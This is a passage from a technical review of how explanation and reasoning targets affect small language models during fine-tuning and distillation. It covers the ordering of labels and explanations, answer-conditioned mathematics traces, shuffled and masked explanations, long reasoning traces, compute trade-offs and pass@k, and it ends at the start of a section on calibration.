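To see what the explanations had changed, the group probed GPT-2 on questions that all three versions answered correctly. The probe estimates the model's next-token prediction at each layer. After answer-first training, the correct label had a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards in 80% of these cases. The same was true from about layer 39 after reasoning-first training and 44 after answer-only training. Learning to explain the label apparently helped the model reach it in earlier layers, even though the explanation came after the label.

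Answer-first training doesn't always beat answer-only training. It did worse on the Chinese language tasks of Shi, Bian and colleagues, probably because long explanations made the label a smaller share of the training loss.

### A large test on dementia prediction

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent comparison. The student reads a person's health history and predicts whether they will develop dementia within five years. The data cover 8,802 people who did and 33,764 similar people who did not. Each history lists about 18 diagnoses, test results and lifestyle factors, drawn from 1,167 possible entries, and gives the person's age at each. No single entry determines the answer, so the student has to combine many weak signals.

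GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations for the training data from each history and its correct label. Each explanation was either a paragraph of six to eight sentences or three short steps.

Su and colleagues mainly use ROC-AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who developed dementia than to a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The risk score depends on how much more probable 1 is than 0 at the point where the student writes its label, which is either 1 or 0.

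One study fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of target, three amounts of data and four learning rates. This produced 72 trained students, each run with seven decoding settings, for a total of 504 configurations. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for answer-only targets, 0.604 with the paragraph first and 0.592 with the steps first. The best paragraph-first configuration scored 0.698, below the answer-only median of 0.755.

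Training on ten times as many records widened the gap, raising the answer-only score by 0.065 and the paragraph-first score by only 0.030. The gap was also wider for Qwen3-8B, which had stronger reasoning training than Qwen2.5. Qwen3-8B scored higher than Qwen2.5 with answers alone (0.750 against 0.719) but lower with the paragraph first (0.587 against 0.620).

Moving the same paragraph to after the label removed the loss. These are the ROC-AUC scores from a separate experiment on order:

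| Student | Answer-only | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

On a second measure, which gives more weight to false alarms, Qwen3-8B did slightly better when trained on answers alone. So answer-first training matched answer-only training here but was not clearly better.

ROC-AUC probably exaggerates the harm from reasoning first. An answer-only student can give one person a risk of 30% and another 35%, but a student that has just written that the record supports a diagnosis of dementia is almost certain to write a 1 next. Its scores bunch near 0 and 1, which loses much of the information about who is at greater risk. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, seems to have a similar effect on answer-only students. At a low temperature, it cut their mean ROC-AUC from about 0.77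 to 0.615, presumably because discarding one of the two labels turned every score into 0 or 1.

The harm also appears in plain accuracy. On 853 test cases, the best answer-only configuration produced 26 false alarms and missed 98 people who developed dementia, for an accuracy of 85.5%. The best paragraph-first configuration produced 86 false alarms and missed 112 people. Its accuracy was 76.8%, slightly below the 77.8% that would come from predicting that nobody would develop dementia.

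A repeat with cardiovascular disease was less clear-cut. It used 1,533 records and one training run for each target. The answer-only student ranked people slightly better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.669 against 0.632 for the paragraph-first student. But it almost never predicted the disease, and identified only 2.9% of the people who went on to develop it, while the paragraph-first student identified 12.3%.

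### Explanations written with the answer in view

Su and colleagues found little evidence of the simplest possible cause, bad explanations. A clinical expert rated a sample of their explanations for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and faithfulness to the record. The average ratings ranged from 7.0 to 8.7, apparently out of 10.

Su and colleagues also put five worked cases with explanations into the prompts of untuned models. Mean ROC-AUC was 0.563 when these models reasoned without examples and 0.648 with them. They take this as evidence that the explanations contain useful information. But they did not test five cases with labels and no explanations, so the labels alone may have produced the gain.

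They attribute this to the teacher and the student having different tasks. The teacher, GPT-5.4, received each person's outcome and only had to produce reasons for it, but the student has to write its reasons before predicting the outcome.

In one training example, the reasoning begins with the statement that a man has "multiple mid-to-late life factors that plausibly precede" dementia. A teacher would be unlikely to write that about someone with the opposite label, so once the student has written it, the label at the end is almost fixed. The prediction is effectively made in the opening words, which describe either a high or a low risk. In training, those words are a few tokens among a hundred or more, most of which are about wording. When the label comes first, the prediction is made in a single token that depends only on the record.

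The student's mistakes fit this account. The best answer-only configuration correctly classified 119 people whom the best paragraph-first one misclassified. Of these, 77 never developed dementia, but the paragraph-first student flagged them because of factors such as smoking, high body weight or weak scores on cognitive tests. Such factors belong in a plausible explanation, but many people without dementia have them too. The other 42 developed dementia, but the student predicted that they would not, because their records contained no explicit dementia code.

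All of the explanations came from a teacher that knew the label, so the dementia experiment can't separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of having any explanation before the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of knowing the answer in mathematics. Qwen3-8B solved the same 935 problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. The group kept only solutions with the right final answer and trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

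| Test | Trained on ordinary solutions | Trained on solutions written with the answer in view |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME, olympiad-level problems | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The untuned model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so its own ordinary solutions did not hurt its performance. The drop in score was zero on the easiest problems and about 20 points on the two hardest levels. In the same experiment with seven other models, the drop ranged from 1 to 30 points and was largest for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

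Most of the damage came from the instruction to reason towards a known result, and only a small part came from seeing the answer. The student scored 90.7% on MATH-500 when the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result before stating it, and 93.7% when the prompt offered the answer only for a final check.

Solutions written under that instruction often stated the answer near the start and then justified it. Lee and colleagues trained one student on the 438 solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the text, and another on the remaining 497. The first scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. Ordinary solutions to the same two groups of problems worked equally well as training data, so the problems didn't cause the difference. Deleting the line where the answer first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text, raised the first student's score to 88.8%.

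When a teacher model fails a problem, developers often show it the answer and ask again so that they can keep the problem in the training data, as in the self-taught reasoner method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Lee and colleagues found that this lowered the student's score by 4 points even when it was done only for the failed problems. Filtering by final answer can't detect the flaw in these solutions, because they all end with the correct answer.

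The parallel with dementia prediction is only partial. The mathematics students already solved nearly every test problem before training, and no student in the experiment trained on answers alone. The students trained on mathematics with the answer in view scored no lower on two multiple-choice tests after training, but they had never trained on multiple-choice explanations, so this doesn't show that such explanations are safe. The explanations that Wadhwa and colleagues used were written by a teacher that had been given the label, yet they raised accuracy even when they came before the label.

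### Blanks, fillers and length

Reasoning-first targets might also lower accuracy because they are long. To test this, Zhu and colleagues took three of the datasets on which reasoning had lowered accuracy and replaced each explanation with a row of numbered placeholder tokens. Every record in a dataset had the same row, which matched the average length of that dataset's explanations (55 tokens for the word-sense questions in WiC, 38 for QQP and 32 for Winogrande). Accuracy returned to about the level of answer-only training.

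The student still wrote as many tokens before its answer, and the answer still made up just as small a share of the target. The layout, the length and the token counts in the loss therefore can't explain the harm by themselves. However, the student soon learns to predict the placeholders perfectly, and they then stop contributing to the loss.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the explanations caused the harm, but the difficulty of writing them could also be responsible. The student can make mistakes in an explanation even if every explanation in the training data was sound. Replacing the explanation with a row of placeholders removes both the misleading content and the difficulty.

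Other tests also indicate that length matters little. Wadhwa and colleagues put copies of one meaningless token before the label when training GPT-2. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 copies, then levelled off and eventually fell, and it never matched the accuracy with real explanations. A little extra computation apparently helped, but less than the content of the text did. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues shortened the ordinary solutions to the length of those written with the answer in view, and the student still scored 95.0%.

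### Shuffled and masked words

Shuffling keeps an explanation's length and vocabulary but destroys its meaning. It also makes the text almost impossible to predict, because the order follows no rule the student could learn. Wadhwa and colleagues trained students on shuffled explanations in both positions. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy.

| Training target | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
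|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 63.1% | 60.2% | 59.1% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6% | 41.6% | 32.9% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% | 70.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6% | 70.2% | 70.6% |

For the other two students, too, shuffling lowered scores by 25 to 54 points when the explanation came first and by at most 3 points when it came last.

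Bad reasoning alone can't explain some of the low scores. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%, but the three students that wrote shuffled text first scored between 20.5% and 45.3%. They probably often failed to produce a usable answer. That happened in a related experiment, where the group replaced some of the words with a mask symbol. When it masked many words, students that wrote the explanation first produced long runs of the symbol and often hit the length limit before answering.

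Masking up to about a fifth of the words made little difference, whether the explanation came before or after the label. When the explanation came first, accuracy fell quickly with 40% or more of the words masked, and at 60% the student did worse than one trained on answers alone. An explanation placed after the label kept helping until more than 60% of its words were masked, beyond which the student matched answer-only training.

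This is close to the theoretical case in which no rule available to the learner can reproduce the steps, and the learner does better by ignoring them. A student that gives its answer first can ignore them because mistakes in the explanation come too late to change the answer.

### Why text after the label can help

If the order of the words after the label hardly matters, the gain must come mostly from which words are there. To find the important ones, Wadhwa and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a GPT-2 student that writes its explanation before the label. This method starts from an empty version of the text, restores it in small steps and adds up how much each token changes the model's output for the label.

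Placing only the highest-scoring words after the label worked as well as the full explanation. GPT-2 scored 71.3% on CommonsenseQA with the selected words and 70.9% with the full explanation. On OpenbookQA, it scored 74.9% with the selected words and 70.3% with the full explanation. Shuffling the selected words made almost no difference. Words that people chose for QuaRel also helped, but less than the full explanation. With words chosen by Word2Vec, an older technique for measuring word similarity, all the students scored within 1.4 points of answer-only training.

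In the question about pitching, a word such as "strength" links the bodybuilder to the faster throw. Predicting that word may push the network to represent the reason along with the letter of the answer. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time*, a 2026 study that gave models explanations to read and measured how much they helped, offers some indirect support. Wikipedia text on the same topic was almost useless, and much of the benefit came from runs of about three neighbouring words. Local word order mattered more in this study than in the training experiments, perhaps because the models had to use the text and not just learn from it.

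Alderete and colleagues ran the most careful controls in a prompt-safety experiment where an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a one-sentence reason for each human label. In further runs, they replaced the reason with something less relevant. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. The last column shows results on a separate set of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

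| Text after the verdict | Accuracy | Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 66.0% |
| The same sentence every time | 78.2% | 58.1% |
| A reason for any other prompt | 80.3% | 44.3% |
| A reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% | 40.7% |
| The prompt's own reason | 82.7% | 29.1% |

The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason but didn't improve accuracy, so the longer target can't explain the gain. Replacing each reason with one for a different prompt kept 42% of the gain, or 60% when the two prompts had the same label. The rest of the gain depended on content specific to the prompt.

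Surprisingly, even reasons written for unrelated prompts helped. The student learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which that sentence added almost nothing to the loss. The student could never predict the unrelated reasons, so the loss on that text stayed high until the end. Such text may keep the student from fitting the labels too aggressively. Halving the learning rate also helped, raising the label-only student's accuracy by 1.7 points, to about the level of the student trained with unrelated reasons. The full 4.0-point gain would therefore probably be smaller against a well-tuned baseline. When the group trained all the weights instead of LoRA adapters, adding reasons raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, too little to rule out chance.

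The effect was larger on unfamiliar prompts. On synthetic prompts, including disguised attempts to get harmful answers, adding reasons raised accuracy from 55.7% to 69.0% with LoRA and from 57.7% to 68.7% with full fine-tuning. On real user traffic, adding reasons raised accuracy by about 8 points with either method.

The teacher already knew the label when it wrote these reasons, a practice that did much harm in mathematics. When the reasons come after the verdict, this creates no mismatch, because the student also has a verdict by the time it starts to explain.

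### Mistakes in the training text

Ordinary mistakes are a more practical concern than shuffling or masking, which produce text that no teacher would write. These mistakes may do less harm than one would expect. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained students on long solutions by much weaker teachers, with or without filtering out the wrong ones. Their smallest student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved 60.2% of a set of competition problems before training.

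| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy | Student trained on all its solutions | Student trained on correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

Removing the wrong solutions added 17 points with the weaker teacher and 8 with the stronger one, even though it left fewer examples, so wrong content clearly hurts. But the student still gained 11 points from the stronger teacher's unfiltered solutions, which probably contained many errors, since that teacher failed about four in ten test problems. Some of that gain may come from learning the format, because the baseline is an untuned model.

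Reasoning from another question also seems to hurt when it comes before the answer. Alderete and colleagues cite a 2026 study of small medical models by Martinelli, Papa and Pereira, in which student models learned more when each explanation matched its question than when explanations were shuffled across questions.

Calling reasoning text "noise" can mean that it is wrong, that the student can't reproduce it, or that it is too long. The evidence is strongest for the second problem, which explains both the collapse with shuffled words and the recovery in dementia prediction when accurate explanations were moved after the label. Wrong training text also matters, most clearly in mathematics. But on classification tasks, the explanations in the training data were often good, and the errors appeared when the student wrote its own. The evidence that length alone does harm is the weakest, at least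 for explanations of a few dozen tokens.

### Answers that need calculation

An answer-first student has to reach its answer in the same fixed number of network layers as an answer-only one. Training on the reasoning text might still improve that answer, without the student having to write any reasoning before it. In the muffin problem, learning to write "3 trays of 8 muffins make 24 muffins" after the answer might teach the network to work out 24 internally before it writes 19. This could help with one or two short steps, but it is much less likely to help when each step depends on the one before and the whole chain doesn't fit into a single pass, as with parity.

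There is little direct evidence on arithmetic. Hsieh and colleagues' student models needed less data on SVAMP without writing out any steps when answering. This is encouraging, but the paper's example of an arithmetic answer is the expression (11 × 15) − 16, not the number 149. If the SVAMP targets had the same form, the student only had to set up the calculation, not carry it out. Wadhwa and colleagues, who tested no arithmetic, cite earlier prompting experiments in which large models did no better with a chain of thought after the answer than with none.

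Solutions that state their answer early give another reason for caution. Lee and colleagues trained some students on solutions written with the answer in view. These students stated their final answer in the first fifth of their reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for students trained on ordinary solutions. They also wrote longer responses, although their training examples were shorter, and gave no answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. They could still check an early answer and change it, whereas an answer-first student that stops after its answer cannot.

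## Experiments that vary model size, trace length and compute

A small model that has to calculate before it answers must write out the steps itself, so how much it gains from training on reasoning depends on which steps it can write reliably. Since early 2025, developers have often trained small models on the traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. These traces are thousands of tokens long and include checks, revisions and restarts. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters can get much worse at mathematics after training on several thousand of them. They tend to do better when trained on short solutions, and sometimes when trained on the output of a weaker teacher model.

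### A drop and a partial recovery

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, each paired with one correct reasoning trace from DeepSeek-R1. Their six training sets ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems.

| Student | Before training | After 8,000 traces | After more traces |
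|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14% | Markedly lower | 11% after 220,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24% | About 6% | 15% after 220,000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% | 45% | 66% after 32,000 |

Gemma lost about three quarters of its accuracy, the largest fall in the study. Every model improved again with more traces, but the larger ones recovered sooner and further. The 14-billion-parameter student was well above its starting accuracy after 16,000 traces, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen slightly passed its own after 32,000. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen and Gemma never regained their starting accuracy. The curve resembles the one Takanami and Pehlevan derived for linear regression, where a little more reasoning data can make the student's errors grow faster.

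The training schedule may explain part of the curve. Luo and colleagues raised the batch size, the number of examples behind each weight update, from 8 for the smallest set to 128 for the two largest, and cut the number of passes over the data from four to two. Every student therefore received between 3,000 and 4,000 updates, all with the same peak learning rate. An update based on 8 examples is much noisier than one based on 128, and the noise can lower accuracy by itself. A student trained on 8,000 traces with a lower learning rate might have lost less accuracy.

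The models also wrote short worked solutions before fine-tuning, so the experiment replaced short reasoning with long reasoning. The drop in scores is not evidence that the models would have done better if trained on answers alone.

Luo and colleagues continued training three of the Qwen students with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Students that had first trained on 8,000 traces still scored below those that had skipped the traces, while students that had trained on 128,000 improved faster and finished higher. Even the 0.5-billion-parameter student, which scored lower after training on the traces than before it, ended 13% above the baseline after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to add reinforcement learning could therefore be wrong to reject long traces because of the score before that stage.

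### Why the longer responses were less accurate

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate as responses grow longer. They argue that a student model trained on few examples first copies the most visible pattern in the traces, which is to stop and reconsider, and that this lengthens its responses.

The first part of this account has good support. Fine-tuning on only 8,000 traces raised the share of Qwen responses that reconsidered earlier work from under 5% to about 75%. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter students, these responses were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others, although harder problems may also lead to both more reconsidering and longer responses.

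To test the second part, the group wrote 400 arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations each that require only the four basic operations. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on 8,000 traces lowered its accuracy by 30% and lengthened its average response from about 600 tokens to 3,600. With more traces, accuracy gradually recovered.

One of the problems was

(14 × 21 × 38 + 32 + 23 + 31 + 3) − 11 + 59 + 71 + 60,

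which equals 11,440. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen solved it in a few lines before training. After 8,000 traces, it correctly reached 11,250 and then had to add 59. It wrote that 11,250 + 50 is 11,290, ten too low, and carried the mistake to a final answer of 11,430. On the way it went back over the sum several times, made the same slip each time, and marked the line "Correct". The version trained on 64,000 traces also checked its work repeatedly, but got the sum right.

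In this example, the student made a single early mistake and none of its checks caught it. It had learned to write the words of a check without learning to catch the error. The wider result is a correlation between accuracy and response length, since both changed with the amount of training and the same student was never made to write more or less. Poor training could cause both long responses and wrong answers without either causing the other.

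A student can also fail without making a wrong step, by repeating itself until it reaches the length limit. Such a response counts as wrong even if the student could have solved the problem, so accuracy alone can't distinguish bad reasoning from a failure to finish. According to *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition caused more than 60% of the wrong responses of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on long DeepSeek traces. Training on shorter Gemini traces led to less repetition.

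### Short solutions and smaller teachers

If length is the problem, small student models should learn better from short solutions. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this with ten students and 7,500 competition problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, wrote short solutions. In a second comparison, both teachers wrote ordinary solutions, but one had 72 billion parameters and the other 3 billion. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

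| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
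| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 53.3 |

Every student of up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while every larger student did better with long traces. Training on the large teacher's outputs became more effective than training on the small teacher's at a smaller student size, about 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues call this pattern the small model learnability gap.

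The pattern across sizes is more convincing than any single row. Two of the five tests appear to have only 30 and 40 questions, and all five count equally, so one extra correct answer on the smallest test adds about 0.7 points to the average. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.8 points higher with the small teacher, a difference that could come from one question, but its 7-point advantage with short solutions is too large to explain that way. The long and short solutions also came from different models, so length is only one of the differences between them.

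Parameter count doesn't fully explain the disadvantage of long traces either. The disadvantage was far smaller when the group repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is the same size as the general 1.5-billion-parameter model but has had much more training in mathematics. It was larger in base models than in instruction-tuned ones. A student model already trained in the subject and in answering questions has less to learn from each trace.

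Training on a mixture of long traces and short solutions worked better than training on either alone. With one long trace for every four short solutions, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions only. It wrote about 1,250 tokens per response, compared with 580 when trained only on short solutions and 3,400 when trained only on long traces. Training on a mixture of solutions from the large and small teachers, in the same proportion, gave a score of 45.8, about 6 points higher than training on either teacher's solutions alone.

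The group chose the 1:4 ratio because it gave this student the best average on the same five tests, so the student's gain is probably a little inflated. Llama-3.2-3B is a fairer check because the group chose the ratio using another model. It also improved, from 33.1 with short solutions to 35.1 with the mixture.

None of these students learned from answers alone, since even the "short" solutions contain reasoning and run to hundreds of tokens. The gap therefore reflects the choice of reasoning text and does not show whether a 0.5-billion-parameter student should be trained on reasoning at all.

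### Traces that the student finds probable

A teacher's accuracy is not enough to predict how well its student will do, because the student also needs text it can learn to write. Two teachers that both answered correctly produced Llama students 21 points apart. Li and colleagues looked at which tokens changed rank most in the student's predictions after training on long traces or on the large teacher's solutions. Most were stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let", so some of the training evidently taught the student a way of writing.

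*In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) attributes the harm to tokens that the student assigns low probability. The loss is highest on these tokens, so a few of them can dominate the training signal from a long trace that the student otherwise predicts well.

Their remedy reverses speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a large model. In the ordinary version, a small model drafts the next tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. In reverse speculative decoding, the teacher proposes each token and the student decides:

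1. The teacher samples a next token, given the problem and the text so far.
2. The student computes the probability that it would give to that token.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the token stays. If not, the student supplies a token of its own.
4. The teacher continues from the resulting text.

The teacher steers the resulting trace, but the trace contains almost nothing to which the student assigns very low probability. The developer then fine-tunes the student on this trace in the usual way.

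Kim and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-0.6B. Direct training on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1, lowered the student's average score on reasoning tests by 20.5%, while training on the filtered traces raised it by 4.9%. But the two sets differ in more than the filter. A 7-billion-parameter model was the teacher for the new traces, and it and the student together fully solved only 180 of the problems. For many others, the training set kept only the first 128 tokens. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from training on fewer complete long traces, which gave the student less opportunity to learn harmful patterns from them.

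Traces filtered for Qwen3-0.6B did not help Qwen3-1.7B or small models from other families, which needed traces of their own. This fits the explanation, since different tokens are improbable for each model, but it makes the method more work than using an off-the-shelf dataset. Applying the method repeatedly to the same student also lowered performance.

The simplest way to get text that is probable under the student model is to have the student write it. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training a reasoning model on its own traces with training it on traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The model's own traces worked markedly better. Unexpectedly, it made little difference when arbitrary words replaced the meaningful tags that mark the parts of a trace, but removing the markers caused a sharp drop in performance. However, the students in that study could already reason at length, and the training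 taught them to reason more concisely.

A model has no correct traces of its own for problems it can't solve, and it may gain little from training on its solutions to problems it can. Qwen3-8B scored almost exactly the same on competition problems after Lee and colleagues trained it on its own ordinary solutions. The most useful training text is probably a little beyond what the student would write unaided. Kim and colleagues aim for such text with a token-level filter, and Li and colleagues aim for it with problem-level mixtures.

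### Reasoning and size at equal compute

A developer could use the computation that long traces require to train or run a larger student instead. Boizard and colleagues studied this choice by having one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer each prompt with and without its reasoning mode. They trained students of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the two sets of responses, using 1.3 million general prompts or 300,000 mathematical ones.

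The June 2026 version of *Scale or Reason?* compares students on 18 benchmarks using the Pareto frontier of accuracy and compute. A student is on this frontier if every more accurate student uses more compute. Students trained on ordinary replies were on or near the frontier in most configurations. Students trained on reasoning reached it only on open-ended tasks and only with at least 7 billion parameters. Even in those cases, training first on ordinary replies and then on data containing 25% to 50% reasoning gave most of the gain with much less compute.

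The September 2025 version, *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, used 12 benchmarks and put more weight on accuracy. In one of its main results, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning matched or came close to a 14-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary replies, on mathematics and on general open-ended tasks. However, the smaller student needed more compute per answer. The compute needed to generate a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and reasoning multiplied the compute for an open-ended answer by about 7, so the smaller student used about as much as a 21-billion-parameter model that replies directly. On general multiple-choice questions, reasoning multiplied compute by 10 to 15, and the gain in accuracy was small or inconsistent.

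The earlier version already described ordinary replies as the choice that takes less compute, but it reported a broader advantage for reasoning. Even on general multiple-choice tasks, some students trained on a mixture were on the frontier for training compute, starting at 7 billion parameters. The revision limits the advantage of reasoning to open-ended tasks and focuses on the comparison with a larger student.

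Cutting off student models' long responses lowered accuracy so much that the trade-off between accuracy and compute got worse, even though longer responses were more often wrong. Some problems need more tokens, and a few mathematics scores rose when the models could write twice as much as in training.

When students trained on a mix of reasoning traces and ordinary replies from the start, a 25% to 50% share of reasoning raised their mathematics scores well above those from ordinary replies alone, while their responses stayed concise. However, the results were unstable, and students switched abruptly to writing long traces once reasoning made up more than half of the data. Training on ordinary replies first was steadier than mixing. It was no more accurate than training on reasoning throughout, but it uses less compute.

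In these comparisons, the ordinary replies to mathematics problems contain working, so the mathematical results compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with bare answers. When asked for the limit of ((*n* − 10)/(*n* + 1))^(3*n* + 1) as *n* grows, the teacher with reasoning off still simplified the expression, took logarithms and derived e⁻³³, in 1,417 characters. With reasoning on, it wrote 11,225. A student trained on bare answers would probably have done much worse than one trained on either kind of reasoning. On reading questions, the ordinary reply was often a single sentence, much closer to an answer-only target.

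### One attempt or sixteen

All of these scores measure how often a response is right. A developer who can check answers automatically, for example by running code against tests, may care more about whether any of several attempts succeeds. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that problem

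$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the reported score is the average over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy with sampling.

Pass@1 and pass@16 can rank models differently. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. The first model scores 50% on both measures, and the second scores 30% on pass@1 and 99.7% on pass@16.

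Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a difference of this kind in chess. They trained language models from scratch on records of human games and then fine-tuned them on puzzles. The fine-tuning targets were either the winning moves alone or several possible continuations in chess notation, without words, followed by the moves to play. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move. They tested both kinds of target on models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

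Training on the moves alone improved pass@1 at every model size and gave higher pass@1 than training on traces. At 20 and 50 million parameters, it also improved pass@16. At 200 and 680 million, its pass@16 gain over the pretrained model shrank, and training with traces gave the highest pass@16, especially on harder puzzles. The traces evidently led the larger models to try a wider range of moves, including correct ones they would otherwise rarely have played.

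Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower pass@1. One is that the trace dilutes the loss on the answer. The other is that the model also has to predict the opponent's replies in the trace, and a wrong prediction leads to errors in the rest of the line. When they replaced the predicted replies with the real ones as the model wrote, pass@1 rose. However, the real replies also reveal part of the solution, so this test favors the second explanation.

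The results for the smaller models call for some caution. A 200-million-parameter model wrote the traces, so the two smallest students were learning from a much larger teacher. The experiments also mistakenly left out an adjustment that helps models handle longer inputs. Adding it later improved scores, particularly for smaller models. Leaving it out may have hurt training on traces more than training on answers alone, because targets with traces are longer.

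The pass@16 advantage has limited value for someone who needs a single answer and can't check it. Pass@16 counts a puzzle as solved even if 15 of the 16 attempts fail, but taking the most common of 16 answers helps only if the correct move comes up more often than any wrong one.

### Weakness at the task and number of parameters

Some experiments suggest that weak students gain most from reasoning. In the Bangla study, only the student that did worst with answers alone showed a clear in-domain gain. Luo and colleagues, among others, find that reasoning hurts small students most. These results are compatible because "weak" refers to a student's performance and "small" to its parameter count, and because the Bangla solutions were far shorter than DeepSeek-R1's traces.

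A student model is weak at a task when it can't go straight from the question to the answer. This weakness lowers the answer-only score that reasoning has to beat. Having few parameters also makes each written step less reliable, which lowers the score reasoning can reach, especially when there are many steps.

For example, a student might answer directly with 25% accuracy and get each written step right 95% of the time. As in the earlier example, its answers would be correct 98% of the time after sound reasoning and 10% of the time after unsound reasoning.

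| Length of reasoning | Chance that every step is right | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 77% | 78% | 25% |
| 40 steps | 13% | 21% | 25% |

The same student gains 53 points from short reasoning and loses 4 from long reasoning. Real traces contain checks that can repair a mistake, so a student that checks well may lose less. Checking did not protect the 3-billion-parameter student that kept adding 50 to 11,250 and getting 11,290.

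Size also matters less when a model is already competent in the subject. The Bangla student that gained most was the smallest of the four, with 4 billion parameters, but even before fine-tuning it solved most of the external problems when allowed to write out its working. It was poor at direct answers and good at reasoning, and models with that combination benefit most from reasoning targets. Similarly, the mathematics-trained Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters handled long traces much better than its general counterpart.

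Even very small students can gain from long traces if they see enough of them and start from a low enough level. In experiments by Boizard and colleagues from September 2025, open-ended mathematics scores rose with the share of reasoning data at every model size, including 0.5 billion parameters, whereas the student of that size in *Through the Valley* never recovered its original score. Boizard and colleagues used 1.3 million prompts, started from base models and compared the results with those of the same base models trained on short replies. *Through the Valley* used at most 220,000 traces and started from a model that Qwen's developers had already tuned carefully to write short solutions, so training on long traces had much more earlier tuning to undo.

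## Measurements of confidence and calibration

Of two equally accurate students, one that gives low confidence to its wrong answers is more useful than one that doesn't, because a developer can send its doubtful cases to a person. For its confidence scores to be usable, the student also has to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In the one broad comparison of the two training targets, reasoning-first students were better calibrated on most tasks. But the largest gains in calibration came almost entirely from higher accuracy, so they are weak evidence that the confidence scores themselves improved.

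### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *N* predictions into *M* groups by confidence, typically ten groups that each span 10 percentage points, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

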